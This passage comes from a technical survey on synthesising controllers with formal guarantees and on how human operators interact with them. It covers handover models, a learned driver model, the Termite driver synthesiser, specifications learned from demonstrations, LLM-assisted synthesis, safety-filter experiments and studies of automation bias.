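Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, add the possibility that a takeover fails, for example because of a delay in the interface. The human and the machine share one cost, which they try to minimise. Let d be the extra future cost if the machine stays in control, h the human's cost of taking over, a the machine's cost of taking part in an agreed handover, and p the probability that an override succeeds. Compared with the human already being in control, leaving the machine in control costs d, an override costs (1 − p)d + h on average, and an agreed handover costs h + a. With h = 2, a = 1 and p = 0.8, the best choice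 depends on d as follows:

| d | Leave the machine in control | Override | Agreed handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | Leave |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 | Override |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Agreed handover |

The thresholds in the paper's theorem omit the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the machine in control. With h = 10, a = 1, p = 0.5 and d = 5, they result in a handover that incurs a cost of 11 to avoid a cost of 5. Even if this were corrected, the method would find the lowest-cost policy but wouldn't prove that the system meets a specification.

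### Learning a driver from a simulation

Both of these methods need a model of the person. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, get one from ACT-R, a psychological theory in the form of a program that simulates how people perceive, decide and act in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Their simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road and adjusts its acceleration according to the time headway h, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed:

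$$\Delta a = k_1\,\Delta h + k_2\,(h - h_{\text{follow}})\,\Delta t.$$

The first term responds to changes in the headway, and the second moves it towards the value the driver wants.

This simulation is too complex for synthesis, so the team used the learning algorithm L* to build a simpler model. The algorithm gives the simulated driver various sequences of headway levels and records the responses. If two sequences lead to the same responses to every later input tried, the algorithm treats them as reaching the same state. It then builds an automaton and compares it with the simulated driver on random inputs. If the two differ, the algorithm uses that input as a new example and continues learning until the tests find no more differences.

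With four headway levels, the learned driver model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and input. Each response consists of an acceleration and the mental steps that led to it, such as attending to the car ahead and reading the headway. A real car couldn't observe those steps, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest estimating a driver's state from signs such as gaze direction. They haven't yet built this into the method.

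The synthesis tool UPPAAL then solves a game between the automation on one side and the learned driver, the other car and sensor errors on the other. The automation normally accepts the driver's acceleration. If the risk is low, it gives a hint so that the driver checks the headway again, and if the risk is high, it brakes. Here the machine takes control from the person, which is the reverse of the design by Li and colleagues.

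If no winning strategy exists, the designer can refine the model of the driver or let the automation do more. For example, if hints alone can't prevent a collision because the driver may ignore them, the designer can add braking and solve the game again. The level of automation then rises only when a lower one isn't enough. The case study doesn't show this adjustment because its three modes were sufficient.

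The tool found a strategy that keeps the driver's car behind the other one until it reaches its destination. The printed condition uses a "weak until", so a car that stopped forever would also satisfy it. Hajnorouzi and colleagues checked the strategy on simulation traces and report that it behaved as intended, but the published excerpt doesn't fully match the rules. In the three rows where the automation is in normal mode throughout, the car should always apply the driver's choice, but the driver chooses accelerations of −1, −2 and 0, and the car applies −1, 1 and 1.

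The full method also runs the strategy against the original ACT-R driver and uses any violations to improve the learned model. The team hasn't applied this loop yet, and nothing guarantees that it would converge. They also haven't tested the strategy with real drivers. Unlike real drivers, the learned automaton always responds the same way to the same sequence of inputs.

### What the proof covers after a handover

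Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the call to take over comes in time for an operator with reaction time T. It doesn't guarantee that the operator takes over, or that they succeed if they do. Sadigh leaves it to future work to develop a guarantee that includes a model of the operator.

In the game, the operator can't do better than the automatic controller. Li and colleagues give both the same inputs and the same possible moves, and a counterstrategy wins against anyone who has only those. If car C follows the counterstrategy to the end, the driver loses sight of B just as the software would. A handover can therefore help only if the environment turns out to be less hostile than the counterstrategy, or if the operator has information or options that the model leaves out. For example, a driver might see B over the roof of C, or know where B is going. Both possibilities are good reasons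 to call a person, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Methods for returning control to the automatic controller are also incomplete. Li and colleagues suggest that the software keep checking whether the controller could meet the specification again, under its assumptions, and alert the driver when it can. The driver stays in control until then, however long that takes.

### Earlier calls

A designer can give the operator more time by choosing a larger T, but earlier calls are more often unnecessary. Suppose that at each step the environment randomly picks one of four moves, only one of which brings failure closer. If a call comes when one more harmful move would cause a failure, the failure follows in one case out of four. If three more are needed, it follows in one out of 64. The operator would then often take over unnecessarily, which the criterion of minimal intervention was meant to prevent.

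Better estimates of reaction time could reduce this problem. The University of York's *Safe SCAD* project trained a neural network to predict how quickly a distracted driver would take over. The team also measured the uncertainty of these predictions and accounted for it when synthesising the controller. A car could then alert an attentive driver later than a distracted one.

Time alone isn't enough for a handover to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a takeover button offers little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It recommends that during a handover the system tell the operator about the current state, the hazard, the task, its limits, the available actions and the time left to respond. The system should also record whether the operator has taken control, since otherwise each may leave the other to act. Li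 and colleagues' advisory signal is a single bit, but the software could also show the driver which assumption has failed.

### A fallback that doesn't need the operator

Some hazards develop too fast for any warning to help, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves these to automatic protection. *Argus* (2025) describes such a design for self-driving cars. When a monitor detects a hazard, control passes to a simple rule-based driving program instead of a person. The guarantee still holds after the switch because the program keeps the car safe. The guarantee assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of how vehicles move, and it covers only a defined set of hazards. The proof for the program itself rules out stalling and running into a vehicle ahead, but not every kind of accident.

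A fallback can work even when the original specification has become impossible to satisfy, because it can be designed to meet a weaker one. In the car-following example, the specification assumes that B and C never drive into A, so in the model A can stop and remain safe forever, even though it loses B. The driver is then needed only to continue the task, and a slow response causes a delay rather than a crash. On a real motorway, stopping may itself be dangerous, so a designer would need a different fallback.

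The software must switch while the fallback can still win its own game. For safety objectives, the deletion algorithm can compute the situations from which it can do so. In the toy lock example, the fallback could finish closing any open gate and then wait, which is safe from all four situations in the winning region.

A fallback protects the system until the operator gives their first command. If the lock keeper arrives an hour after the call, both gates are still closed. If the keeper then has unrestricted control, they can start opening the downstream gate too early, and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer can prevent this by keeping the unsafe buttons disabled during manual control. But a keeper called because of a faulty sensor may need one of those buttons, for example to open a gate when the sensor wrongly reports that the opposite gate is still open.

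## Human choices made while the controller is being designed

Decisions made while designing the controller partly determine whether a lock keeper has the right button in an emergency. At that stage, people have time to compare alternatives, and software can check each decision before it affects a boat. People can write part of the controller, demonstrate the task, choose among trade-offs, or describe what they want in ordinary language. The proof then needs no assumption about what these people do later, but it covers only the specification that the software checked.

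### Writing part of the code by hand

*Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) describes Termite, a tool for producing device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. Early versions generated the whole driver automatically. After several years, Ryzhyk and Walker concluded that this consistently failed to produce satisfactory code, so they changed the tool to let developers write any part of the driver themselves.

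The example is a jukebox. A drum holds up to 256 records, and an arm moves them to the turntable and back. The controller has four commands: turn the drum, put a record on the turntable, play it, and return it to the drum. It must respond to four events: a customer chooses a record, the drum stops turning, the arm finishes a move, or a record ends. The specification requires the jukebox to keep returning to a state with no unplayed selection, which it can do only by playing every record customers choose. Each command also has a safety condition; for example, the drum may turn only when the arm is up.

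The developer starts with an empty procedure for each event. Termite solves the game and stores the winning moves for every state. Each time the developer asks for the next line of code, it does the following:

1. It simulates all the code so far and collects every state the jukebox could be in at this point.
2. It checks that all these states are winning. If one isn't, the developer's code has broken the specification, and Termite can produce a counterexample.
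3. It looks for one command that wins in all these states. If there is none, it splits the states into groups that each have such a command, and writes an "if ... else" statement.

The developer accepts the generated code for the first two events. For the end of a record, Termite suggests doing nothing. This meets the specification but leaves the record on the turntable, so the next customer has to wait while the arm puts it away. The developer adds the command to lift the record. Termite keeps this line and generates the last procedure to fit it. When the arm finishes a move, the code first checks whether a customer has chosen a record, because the arm may have just put one away with nobody waiting. If the developer had typed "play" instead of "lift", Termite would have rejected it, because the jukebox must not play anything without a selection.

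Both versions are correct, so the extra line reflects a preference. A customer who chooses the same record twice in a row now waits longer, because the arm has to fetch it again. The developer decides which customers should wait, because the specification leaves that open.

### When the code cannot be completed

In a faulty version of the jukebox model, the command to put a record on the turntable has no effect, so no controller can meet the specification. The developer then acts as the controller in a debugger, while Termite picks events that make the controller fail. Termite has a customer choose record 0, which is already in position. The developer types the command to put the record on the turntable and expects the arm to finish its move, but it never does. The developer then goes through the command's code line by line and finds that the line that starts the arm is missing. Ryzhyk and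 Walker report that a typical debugging session takes a few minutes.

Detecting that a draft has no completion can be difficult. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) reports a test on 123 partly written protocols. A tool could complete the original drafts, but the researchers made them impossible to complete by introducing omissions that a reasonable user might make. Their tool, PolySemist, identified 80 as impossible and reached the one-hour limit on the other 43. An earlier tool, Scythe, identified 16. A developer who gets no answer can't tell whether to wait longer or correct the draft.

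Ryzhyk and Walker used Termite for eight real drivers, and it generated between 60 and 90 per cent of the code without help. They draw four lessons, mostly about the remaining work:

- The specifications were longer than the resulting code, at 487 lines compared with 113 for a webcam. Synthesis therefore saves work only if developers can reuse specifications, such as one model of the operating system for many drivers.
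- Finding a mistake in a specification takes much the same knowledge as writing the driver by hand.
- Developers should add one function at a time. Otherwise, they may end up writing the whole driver in the debugger before they find the mistake.
- A practical tool has to combine automation with the developer's own code. Ryzhyk and Walker usually found it easier to change the code than to express a preference in the specification.

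A drawback of the last lesson is that a preference that exists only in the code disappears if someone later regenerates the controller from the specification alone.

### Choosing from a set of trade-offs

A person may find it easier to demonstrate a task than to specify it. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, turn demonstrations into an automaton that accepts various ways of doing the task and gives each a probability. They assume that people demonstrate the ways they prefer more often, so a high probability indicates a strong preference.

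The software arranges the demonstrations in a tree and then merges similar states, so the automaton also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated. The designer writes the safety rules by hand. Two states can merge only if they have the same status under these rules, so the learned task never includes an unsafe sequence.

In one experiment, a robot arm pours three drinks into a cocktail shaker while a person works next to it. It pours from bottles A and B first, in either order, and then from C. The robot learned the task from three demonstrations. The demonstrator prefers to start with A, but B is closer to the robot. The person may borrow a bottle whenever the robot isn't holding one, but not the same bottle twice, and must return it within two robot actions.

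Each strategy has two scores, both better when lower: the distance the arm travels and a preference score, which is −log P for a sequence with learned probability P. The software computes the Pareto front, the set of worst-case score pairs that no other strategy can improve on in both respects. To do this, it works backwards from the finished drink and records which pairs the robot can guarantee from each situation. If the robot moves next, it can guarantee any pair that at least one of its moves makes possible, but if the person moves next, the robot can guarantee only the pairs that remain possible whatever the person does.

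This took about eight minutes and gave the user two options:

| Order | Distance, worst case | Preference cost, worst case | Distance, no interruptions | Preference cost, no interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 4.41 | 12.65 | 3.44 | 7.83 |
| A, B, C | 4.68 | 10.88 | 3.45 | 7.21 |

The preferred order adds 6 per cent to the distance in the worst case, but only 0.3 per cent if nobody borrows a bottle. A bar owner who saw only the worst-case figure might give up the preferred order to save distance, even if interruptions were rare and the saving usually tiny. The proof covers the worst case, but the user also needs the figure for the ordinary case to choose sensibly.

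### Turning play into a strategy

People can sometimes supply decisions that are too hard to compute. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot that has to cross a grid without hitting a fixed or a moving obstacle, while seeing only the cells around it. In this kind of partially observable Markov decision process, the best move can depend on everything the robot has seen so far, and finding a strategy with guarantees is generally intractable.

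Carr and colleagues instead have a person steer the robot through many randomly generated grids. The software counts how often the person chooses each move for each view, and turns these counts into probabilities. It treats similar cases alike, such as moving right to avoid an obstacle on the left and moving left to avoid one on the right. The number of choices needed to estimate the probabilities to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is

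$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 1,060 choices, which the team reduced to 265 by assuming that each choice also covers three similar cases.

PRISM then calculates the resulting strategy's probability of a safe arrival. On a 4 × 4 grid, this was 12.9 per cent at first. When a strategy fails the check, the software identifies the critical situations that cause the failure and puts the person back into them. It then multiplies the probability of the move they choose by 1/s, where s is the average chance of success for that view, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two moves were equally likely and s was 0.25, the chosen move would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. After three rounds, the probability of a safe arrival reached 79.9 per cent, and a fourth round did not improve it.

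If the specification required 90 per cent, the process would stop there without a controller, but this wouldn't show that none exists. The only upper limit the team calculated was 100 per cent, for a robot that can see the whole grid. The strategy may be doing worse than the person could, because it reacts only to the current view, while a person can use a map and remember earlier moves to work out where they are.

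The method handled a 10 × 10 grid with about 45,000 states, but a version of PRISM for such problems ran out of memory at 6 × 6. PRISM was faster on small grids. The guarantee here concerns a recorded strategy that acts alone, whereas the guarantee for shared control of a wheelchair fails if the user's habits change.

### Guidance in ordinary language

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) synthesise control envelopes, the families of safe controllers introduced earlier, for systems with continuous motion. The user can describe the desired solution informally. A language model then proposes the strategy, and a prover checks it.

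In one case study, a forest department has to keep the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, above given minimums. It can release more animals only at unpredictable intervals of any length. In between, the populations follow the equations

$$x' = ax - bxy, \qquad y' = dxy - gy.$$

The user asks for a solution that brings the populations into equilibrium as soon as possible. Both rates of change are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b, so the solution is to release g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators. The populations then stay constant until the next opportunity, however long that takes. The software also works out that this is possible only if the equilibrium is at or above the minimums and neither population starts above its equilibrium level, since the department can't remove animals.

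To find such a solution, the language model first drafts a plan based on the user's request. The software then works backwards through the game and computes the condition that must hold before each step. Where this is too hard, usually with loops or continuous motion, the language model guesses the condition and a prover checks the guess. If the check fails, the language model can attempt a more detailed proof or replace an earlier guess.

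The method solved four of five case studies, with a limit of ten dollars per case study for the language model, GPT-5. The four solutions cost between 0.70 and 5.50 dollars each. The unsolved case was apparently a nuclear coolant system, which used up the whole budget. An earlier tool solved none of the five, and a version of the method without the detailed proofs and guided backtracking solved two. When the task was only to prove that a solution exists, the language model succeeded in all five cases. For the coolant system, this took it less than an hour, compared with three days for a human expert.

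The wording of the request also determines how much people can still decide once the system is running. "Equilibrium as soon as possible" fixes the exact number of animals to release, leaving the foresters no choice. A request for any release that keeps both species above their minimums might have left them a range to choose from.

### Specifications that do not say what their authors meant

The prover in this method checks that the strategy wins the game, but not that it matches the user's request. When Kabra and colleagues removed the planning step, the software found verified solutions for three case studies, one of which was not what the user had asked for.

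Constructing a controller is often no longer the hardest part. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes a circuit, a model checker tests it against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexample to repair it. With two rounds of repairs, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 problems from the SYNTCOMP competition, compared with 1,297 for the best dedicated tool.

The researchers also described 57 of the harder specifications in plain English and had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate them back into formal ones. On average over three runs, about 9 translations were provably equivalent to the original and about 9 were provably different. Another 13 still contained syntax errors after three attempts, and the comparison ran out of time for the remaining 26. Some of the differences may come from ambiguous English rather than translation errors. Gemini then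 designed circuits from its own translations. About 34 circuits provably met the translated specification, but only about 26 of these also provably met the original. The other eight were proven correct only for a translation that may not match what the specification's author intended.

People can't easily catch such errors by reading the formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that researchers in formal methods and robotics make mistakes similar to those of learners when they translate between temporal logic and English. *STL* (2023), an experiment that included people without training in formal methods, concluded that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how clear they are.

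The cocktail experiment contains an example. The safety rule is supposed to prevent the robot from pouring C before A and B, but the printed formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(C \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\neg A \wedge \neg B)).$$

This forbids A and B only in the step immediately after C. A robot could satisfy it by pouring C first, pausing for one step and then pouring A and B. The robot still poured C last, probably because C came last in all the demonstrations.

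Demonstrations can also mislead. In another task, Watanabe and colleagues' robot had to reach a charging station, but if it got wet, it had to dry off on a carpet first. From five demonstrations, it learned both requirements, but it also wrongly learned that it must reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the carpet. Every demonstration that included the carpet happened to end that way. More demonstrations would correct this error, but only if someone notices it in the learned automaton.

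### Explaining why a specification cannot be met

If a specification demands too much, synthesis fails and the designer needs to know why. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In their first example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. The specification is

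$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[(x < 2 \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(y > 1)) \wedge (x \ge 2 \Rightarrow y < x)\big].$$

The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2. In the second step, y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible for a whole number. The software finds this explanation by checking whether any single environment move breaks the specification whatever the controller does, then whether any two moves do, and so on, so the first one it finds is the shortest. If a lock's specification required each gate to open as soon as a boat arrived, the explanation would be two boats arriving at once, one at each gate.

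Some specifications have no fixed sequence like this, because the environment has to react to the controller's answers. Rodríguez and colleagues also search for these conditional explanations, which can be shorter but are harder to follow. One example has a fixed explanation of four steps and a conditional one of two. In the conditional one, the environment plays 7, and its next number depends on whether the controller's answer was negative. The printed solution mistakenly sets the threshold at 5 instead of 0, so a controller that answers 2 could avoid the violation. The team doesn't settle which kind is better. Designers can also ask for realistic explanations, such as ones where the environment's values change gradually.

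*Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) describes how software can detect, before synthesis, requirements that contradict each other and vacuous requirements, which the rest of the specification already ensures. The method's purpose is to simplify the game, but a designer who learned that a requirement had no effect might realise that it was badly written.

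None of this helps when a specification demands too little. Synthesis then succeeds, as it did for the toy lock that never opened its upstream gate, and someone has to examine the controller to notice the problem.

### Controllers that people can read

A controller that counts as simple in theory can still be hard to examine. Randour points out that a strategy without memory may be a huge table with no visible pattern. Some strategies that need a lot of memory are easy to explain. For example, "Wait 100 times, then open the downstream gate" needs about a hundred memory states as a finite-state machine, but an engineer can program it with a single counter.

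The form of the strategy therefore matters as much as its content. Suppose a robot has to reach the centre of a square grid that extends 100 cells in each direction. A table with one move per cell would need about 40,000 entries. A decision tree needs only a few questions, such as "is the robot left of the centre?", however large the grid is. Programs are also readable, but methods for producing them depend heavily on the format of the original problem. Neural networks perform well but are hard to interpret and verify. Randour argues from examples like these and doesn't test which form people understand best.

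Termite's "if ... else" statements work much like a decision tree, but Ryzhyk and Walker still found it difficult to generate clean, readable code automatically. They considered readability important because developers continue to inspect synthesised code. Their practical solution was to let developers set the structure in advance.

Readable rules may still not show why a controller acts as it does. In one run, the cocktail robot poured B and then moved C, although A was next. Watanabe and colleagues explain that this shortened the distance the robot would travel if the person borrowed A. Someone checking the controller could use a decision tree to see when the robot moves C, but might still take the move for a mistake and remove it.

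## How people use the choices and overrides they are given

An operator may mistake a sensible move for an error, follow a wrong recommendation, or rely on a shield so heavily that their own skills decline. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and few have used formally guaranteed controllers, so most of the evidence comes from driving aids, medical software and games.

### A safety filter for racing drivers

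*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two correcting shields, which it calls safety filters, with 83 people in a racing simulator. The car had to stay on the track and avoid another car. A program learned a function Q(x, u) from simulated driving. Q(x, u) estimates the smallest gap there will ever be between the car and the edge of the track or the other car if the car carries out command u in situation x and then moves as safely as possible. V(x) is the highest value of Q(x, u) over all commands u.

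The conventional "last-resort" filter passes on the driver's commands until V(x) falls to zero, then takes over completely with the safest command it has. The team's human-centred filter looks for the command closest to the driver's own command $u_h$ that doesn't use up the safety margin too quickly:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|u - u_h\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x).$$

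The team set γ to 0.7. If the safest driving would keep the car at least 2 metres clear, the filter accepts any command that still allows a gap of 1.4 metres. It therefore steps in earlier and more gently than the last-resort filter. Neither filter comes with a proof, because Q is a neural network's estimate and the team did not verify it.

Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five more without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the human-centred filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. Participants knew only that they might get help. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction.

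Drivers with the human-centred filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. Collisions did not differ significantly between the groups, and the two filters did not differ significantly in overall safety. The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 per cent of the time against 19.7 per cent), but its changes were much smaller on average. Drivers with the human-centred filter felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Unassisted drivers reported the most control, though not significantly more than drivers with the human-centred filter. With fewer than 30 people per group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the filter leaves the sense of control intact.

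These results cast doubt on minimal interference as a measure of how much freedom a shield leaves the driver. A minimally interfering shield changes a command only when it has to, which corresponds to γ = 0. The human-centred filter interfered more often than necessary, yet drivers preferred it to one that intervened only at the last moment. But the filters differ both in when they intervene and in how close they stay to the driver's command, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The team chose γ = 0.7 after a preliminary trial among themselves, and the measurements they report for other values come from a driving program rather than people. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the commands more.

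In the last session, both groups that had used a filter became slower again, while the unassisted group kept improving. Oh and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, although the differences in lap times were not significant.

### A guaranteed controller in a maze

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments with people on a formally guaranteed controller, along with the online study of advice by Schuppe and colleagues. Before the robot starts, the software computes sets of positions and speeds from which some command can always keep it clear of obstacles. These sets play the role of the winning region. If the user's command would take the robot outside them, the software sends the closest command that keeps it inside. The guarantee assumes that the robot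 follows known linear equations, with disturbances within a given bound.

In the experiment, 66 people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, once with the controller and once without. One group used the controller first and the other used it second. Nobody collided while using it. People finished significantly faster with it, even after the team excluded the delays that collisions caused in the unassisted runs. They reported less workload, felt safer and agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions", although the software had changed some of those actions. Perhaps people notice a correction less when they want its result, and everyone in the maze wanted to avoid the walls. A lock keeper might answer differently if the shield blocked their command for a reason they disagreed with.

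The controller also changed how people drove. One participant reported choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" with assistance. This was safe in the simulation because the proof covers aggressive driving too. On a real machine with an inaccurate model, it would bring people closer to obstacles, where the guarantee might fail. People who used the controller first were also slower when they later drove without it, which matters for any design that hands full control to the operator in an emergency.

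### Performance and the sense of control

Stronger assistance often improves results at the expense of the sense of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports this trade-off for a robot that combines the user's commands with its own. *SoftNash* (2025) measures it for virtual fixtures, which are computer-generated forces that guide the user's hand. The statistics imply 12 participants, who rated their sense of agency from 1 to 7:

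| Guidance | Average sense of agency |
|---|---|
| Conventional virtual fixture | 2.05 |
| Softness 1 | 3.68 |
| Softness 2 | 5.39 |
| Softness 8 | 6.18 |
| None | 6.37 |

Most of the gain had appeared by a softness of 2, and workload was lowest between 1 and 2. Accuracy began to fall when the guidance was very soft.

A designer can't soften a safety guarantee in the same way, because a user who can push through the guidance can also push the machine out of the winning region. But the software could block unsafe moves and use gentle guidance for other goals, such as saving fuel.

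People also differ in which kind of control they prefer. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), users steered a telepresence robot either with shared control or by switching between manual and automatic control themselves. The two methods did not differ significantly in efficiency or effort, even when users had a second task. Those who preferred switching often said it gave them more control, while those who preferred sharing found it easier.

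*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Having a third party help program or operate the robot reduced their sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did, and the riskier a task seemed, the more they wanted to keep control. If this carries over to synthesised controllers, letting users help write the specification could increase their sense of control more than giving them more permitted moves. The sample was small, and 18 of the 21 were women, all of them under 35.

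### Wrong advice and rejected advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

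| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used a simulated product with an unusually high error rate, so it doesn't show how often readers make such errors in hospitals.

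People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the other in 3.9 per cent. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

The setting probably explains some of this disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't gave experts tasks that fit their work, and the other studies that did this found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. Lock keepers are closer to the experts, but the radiologists were experts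 too.

For a synthesised safety controller, errors of commission are less dangerous than errors of omission. Following a poor recommendation can waste time but can't violate the specification, because the software recommends only permitted moves. But if the specification lacks a rule, as it did at the Algera complex, an operator who has learned that unsafe buttons never work may assume that a working button is safe. This is an inference from other kinds of automation, because the experiments with guaranteed controllers did not include a faulty specification.

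### Attention and slow takeovers

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone watching a reliable machine has good reason to attend to something else, and a guarantee strengthens that reason.

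A driver who has looked away must notice the request to take over, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on factors such as the driver's age, the traffic and what else the driver was doing.

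The handover method of Li and colleagues needs a single reaction time, T. With steps of one second, T = 3 would cover the average, but the slowest study would need T = 20. Even this might not be enough, because researchers usually measure the time until the driver starts to control the car, not until they control it well. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision during a takeover, so the same T can be safe for one driver and not for another.

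Some cars on the road give far less warning. In tests with two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that takeover requests came only about half a second before the car left its lane. With Li and colleagues' method, a designer who entered a realistic T would at least learn at the design stage that the guarantee couldn't hold. The driving studies tested ordinary driving automation, not handovers with such a guarantee.

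### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar loss of 0.23 with mostly older kinds of AI. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

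In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent and those without one scored 74 per cent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained very little from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

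The experiments score people on a stated goal, such as a correct diagnosis, so they don't show that an operator should have no choices. If a synthesised controller always meets its specification, an operator can't help it do so, but can help with goals that the specification leaves out, and is most useful there. For example, a lock keeper who lets in a second barge doesn't make the lock safer, but saves the barge a wait. To measure the value of permitted moves, an experiment would have to score those goals as well as the specified ones.

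The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. A shield divides the work by making the software responsible for safety and the person responsible for everything else. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

### How many options to show

Methods for permissive strategies are designed to leave as many moves as possible, but people may choose better from a shorter list. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about a forest fire on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, the player chose one burning cell to put out. A trained program scored every burning cell from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only cells that scored within about ε of the best. With ε = 1, the player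 could choose any burning cell, and with ε = 0, usually only the highest-scoring one.

The best results came with ε near 0.1, where players did about 30 per cent better than players without restrictions and 2.3 per cent better than the program alone. This is one of the rarer cases in which a person and a program together do better than either alone, and players did not have to judge when to trust the program.

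Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found something similar for single decisions. They had 2,751 people label blurred images by choosing from lists that a classifier had selected from 16 categories. As long as the list contained the right answer and the image wasn't too easy, people were more accurate with shorter lists. They were less accurate when they could also choose "Other" and give a label outside the list. With that option, they gave the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it.

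Neither experiment gives a general maximum. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of such lists for human decisions "remains elusive", because a guarantee that the list usually contains the right answer may have little to do with what the person needs. The result about "Other" comes from a task where the classifier was right 85 per cent of the time and people alone 76 per cent. It may not apply to a lock keeper with a camera, who may know things that the software doesn't.

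Both experiments used learned scores without a safety guarantee, but a designer can combine the two. Any non-empty selection from the permitted moves keeps a safety guarantee, so the software could compute all safe moves and display only the most useful ones. For a liveness objective, the software must not hide the moves of a live-group forever. The operator should probably still be able to open the full list, since it contains only safe moves and the ranking can't account for everything the operator sees.

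### When the default becomes the decision

A control panel may also preselect a move, which the machine makes unless the operator changes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Operators are therefore likely to leave a default in place in many cases if changing it takes several clicks.

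With a list of safe moves, an operator who always accepts the default still keeps the system safe. With a strategy template, whether that operator meets the liveness requirement depends on the default. If the toy lock's default is "wait" and the keeper never changes it, the downstream gate never opens. The designer can avoid this by taking the defaults from a complete controller that follows the template, such as the one that rotates between the permitted moves. The guarantee then holds if the operator does nothing, but not if the operator keeps changing the default to "wait". This proposal is based on the labelling experiment, which did not involve a synthesised controller.

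### Blocks that come with a reason

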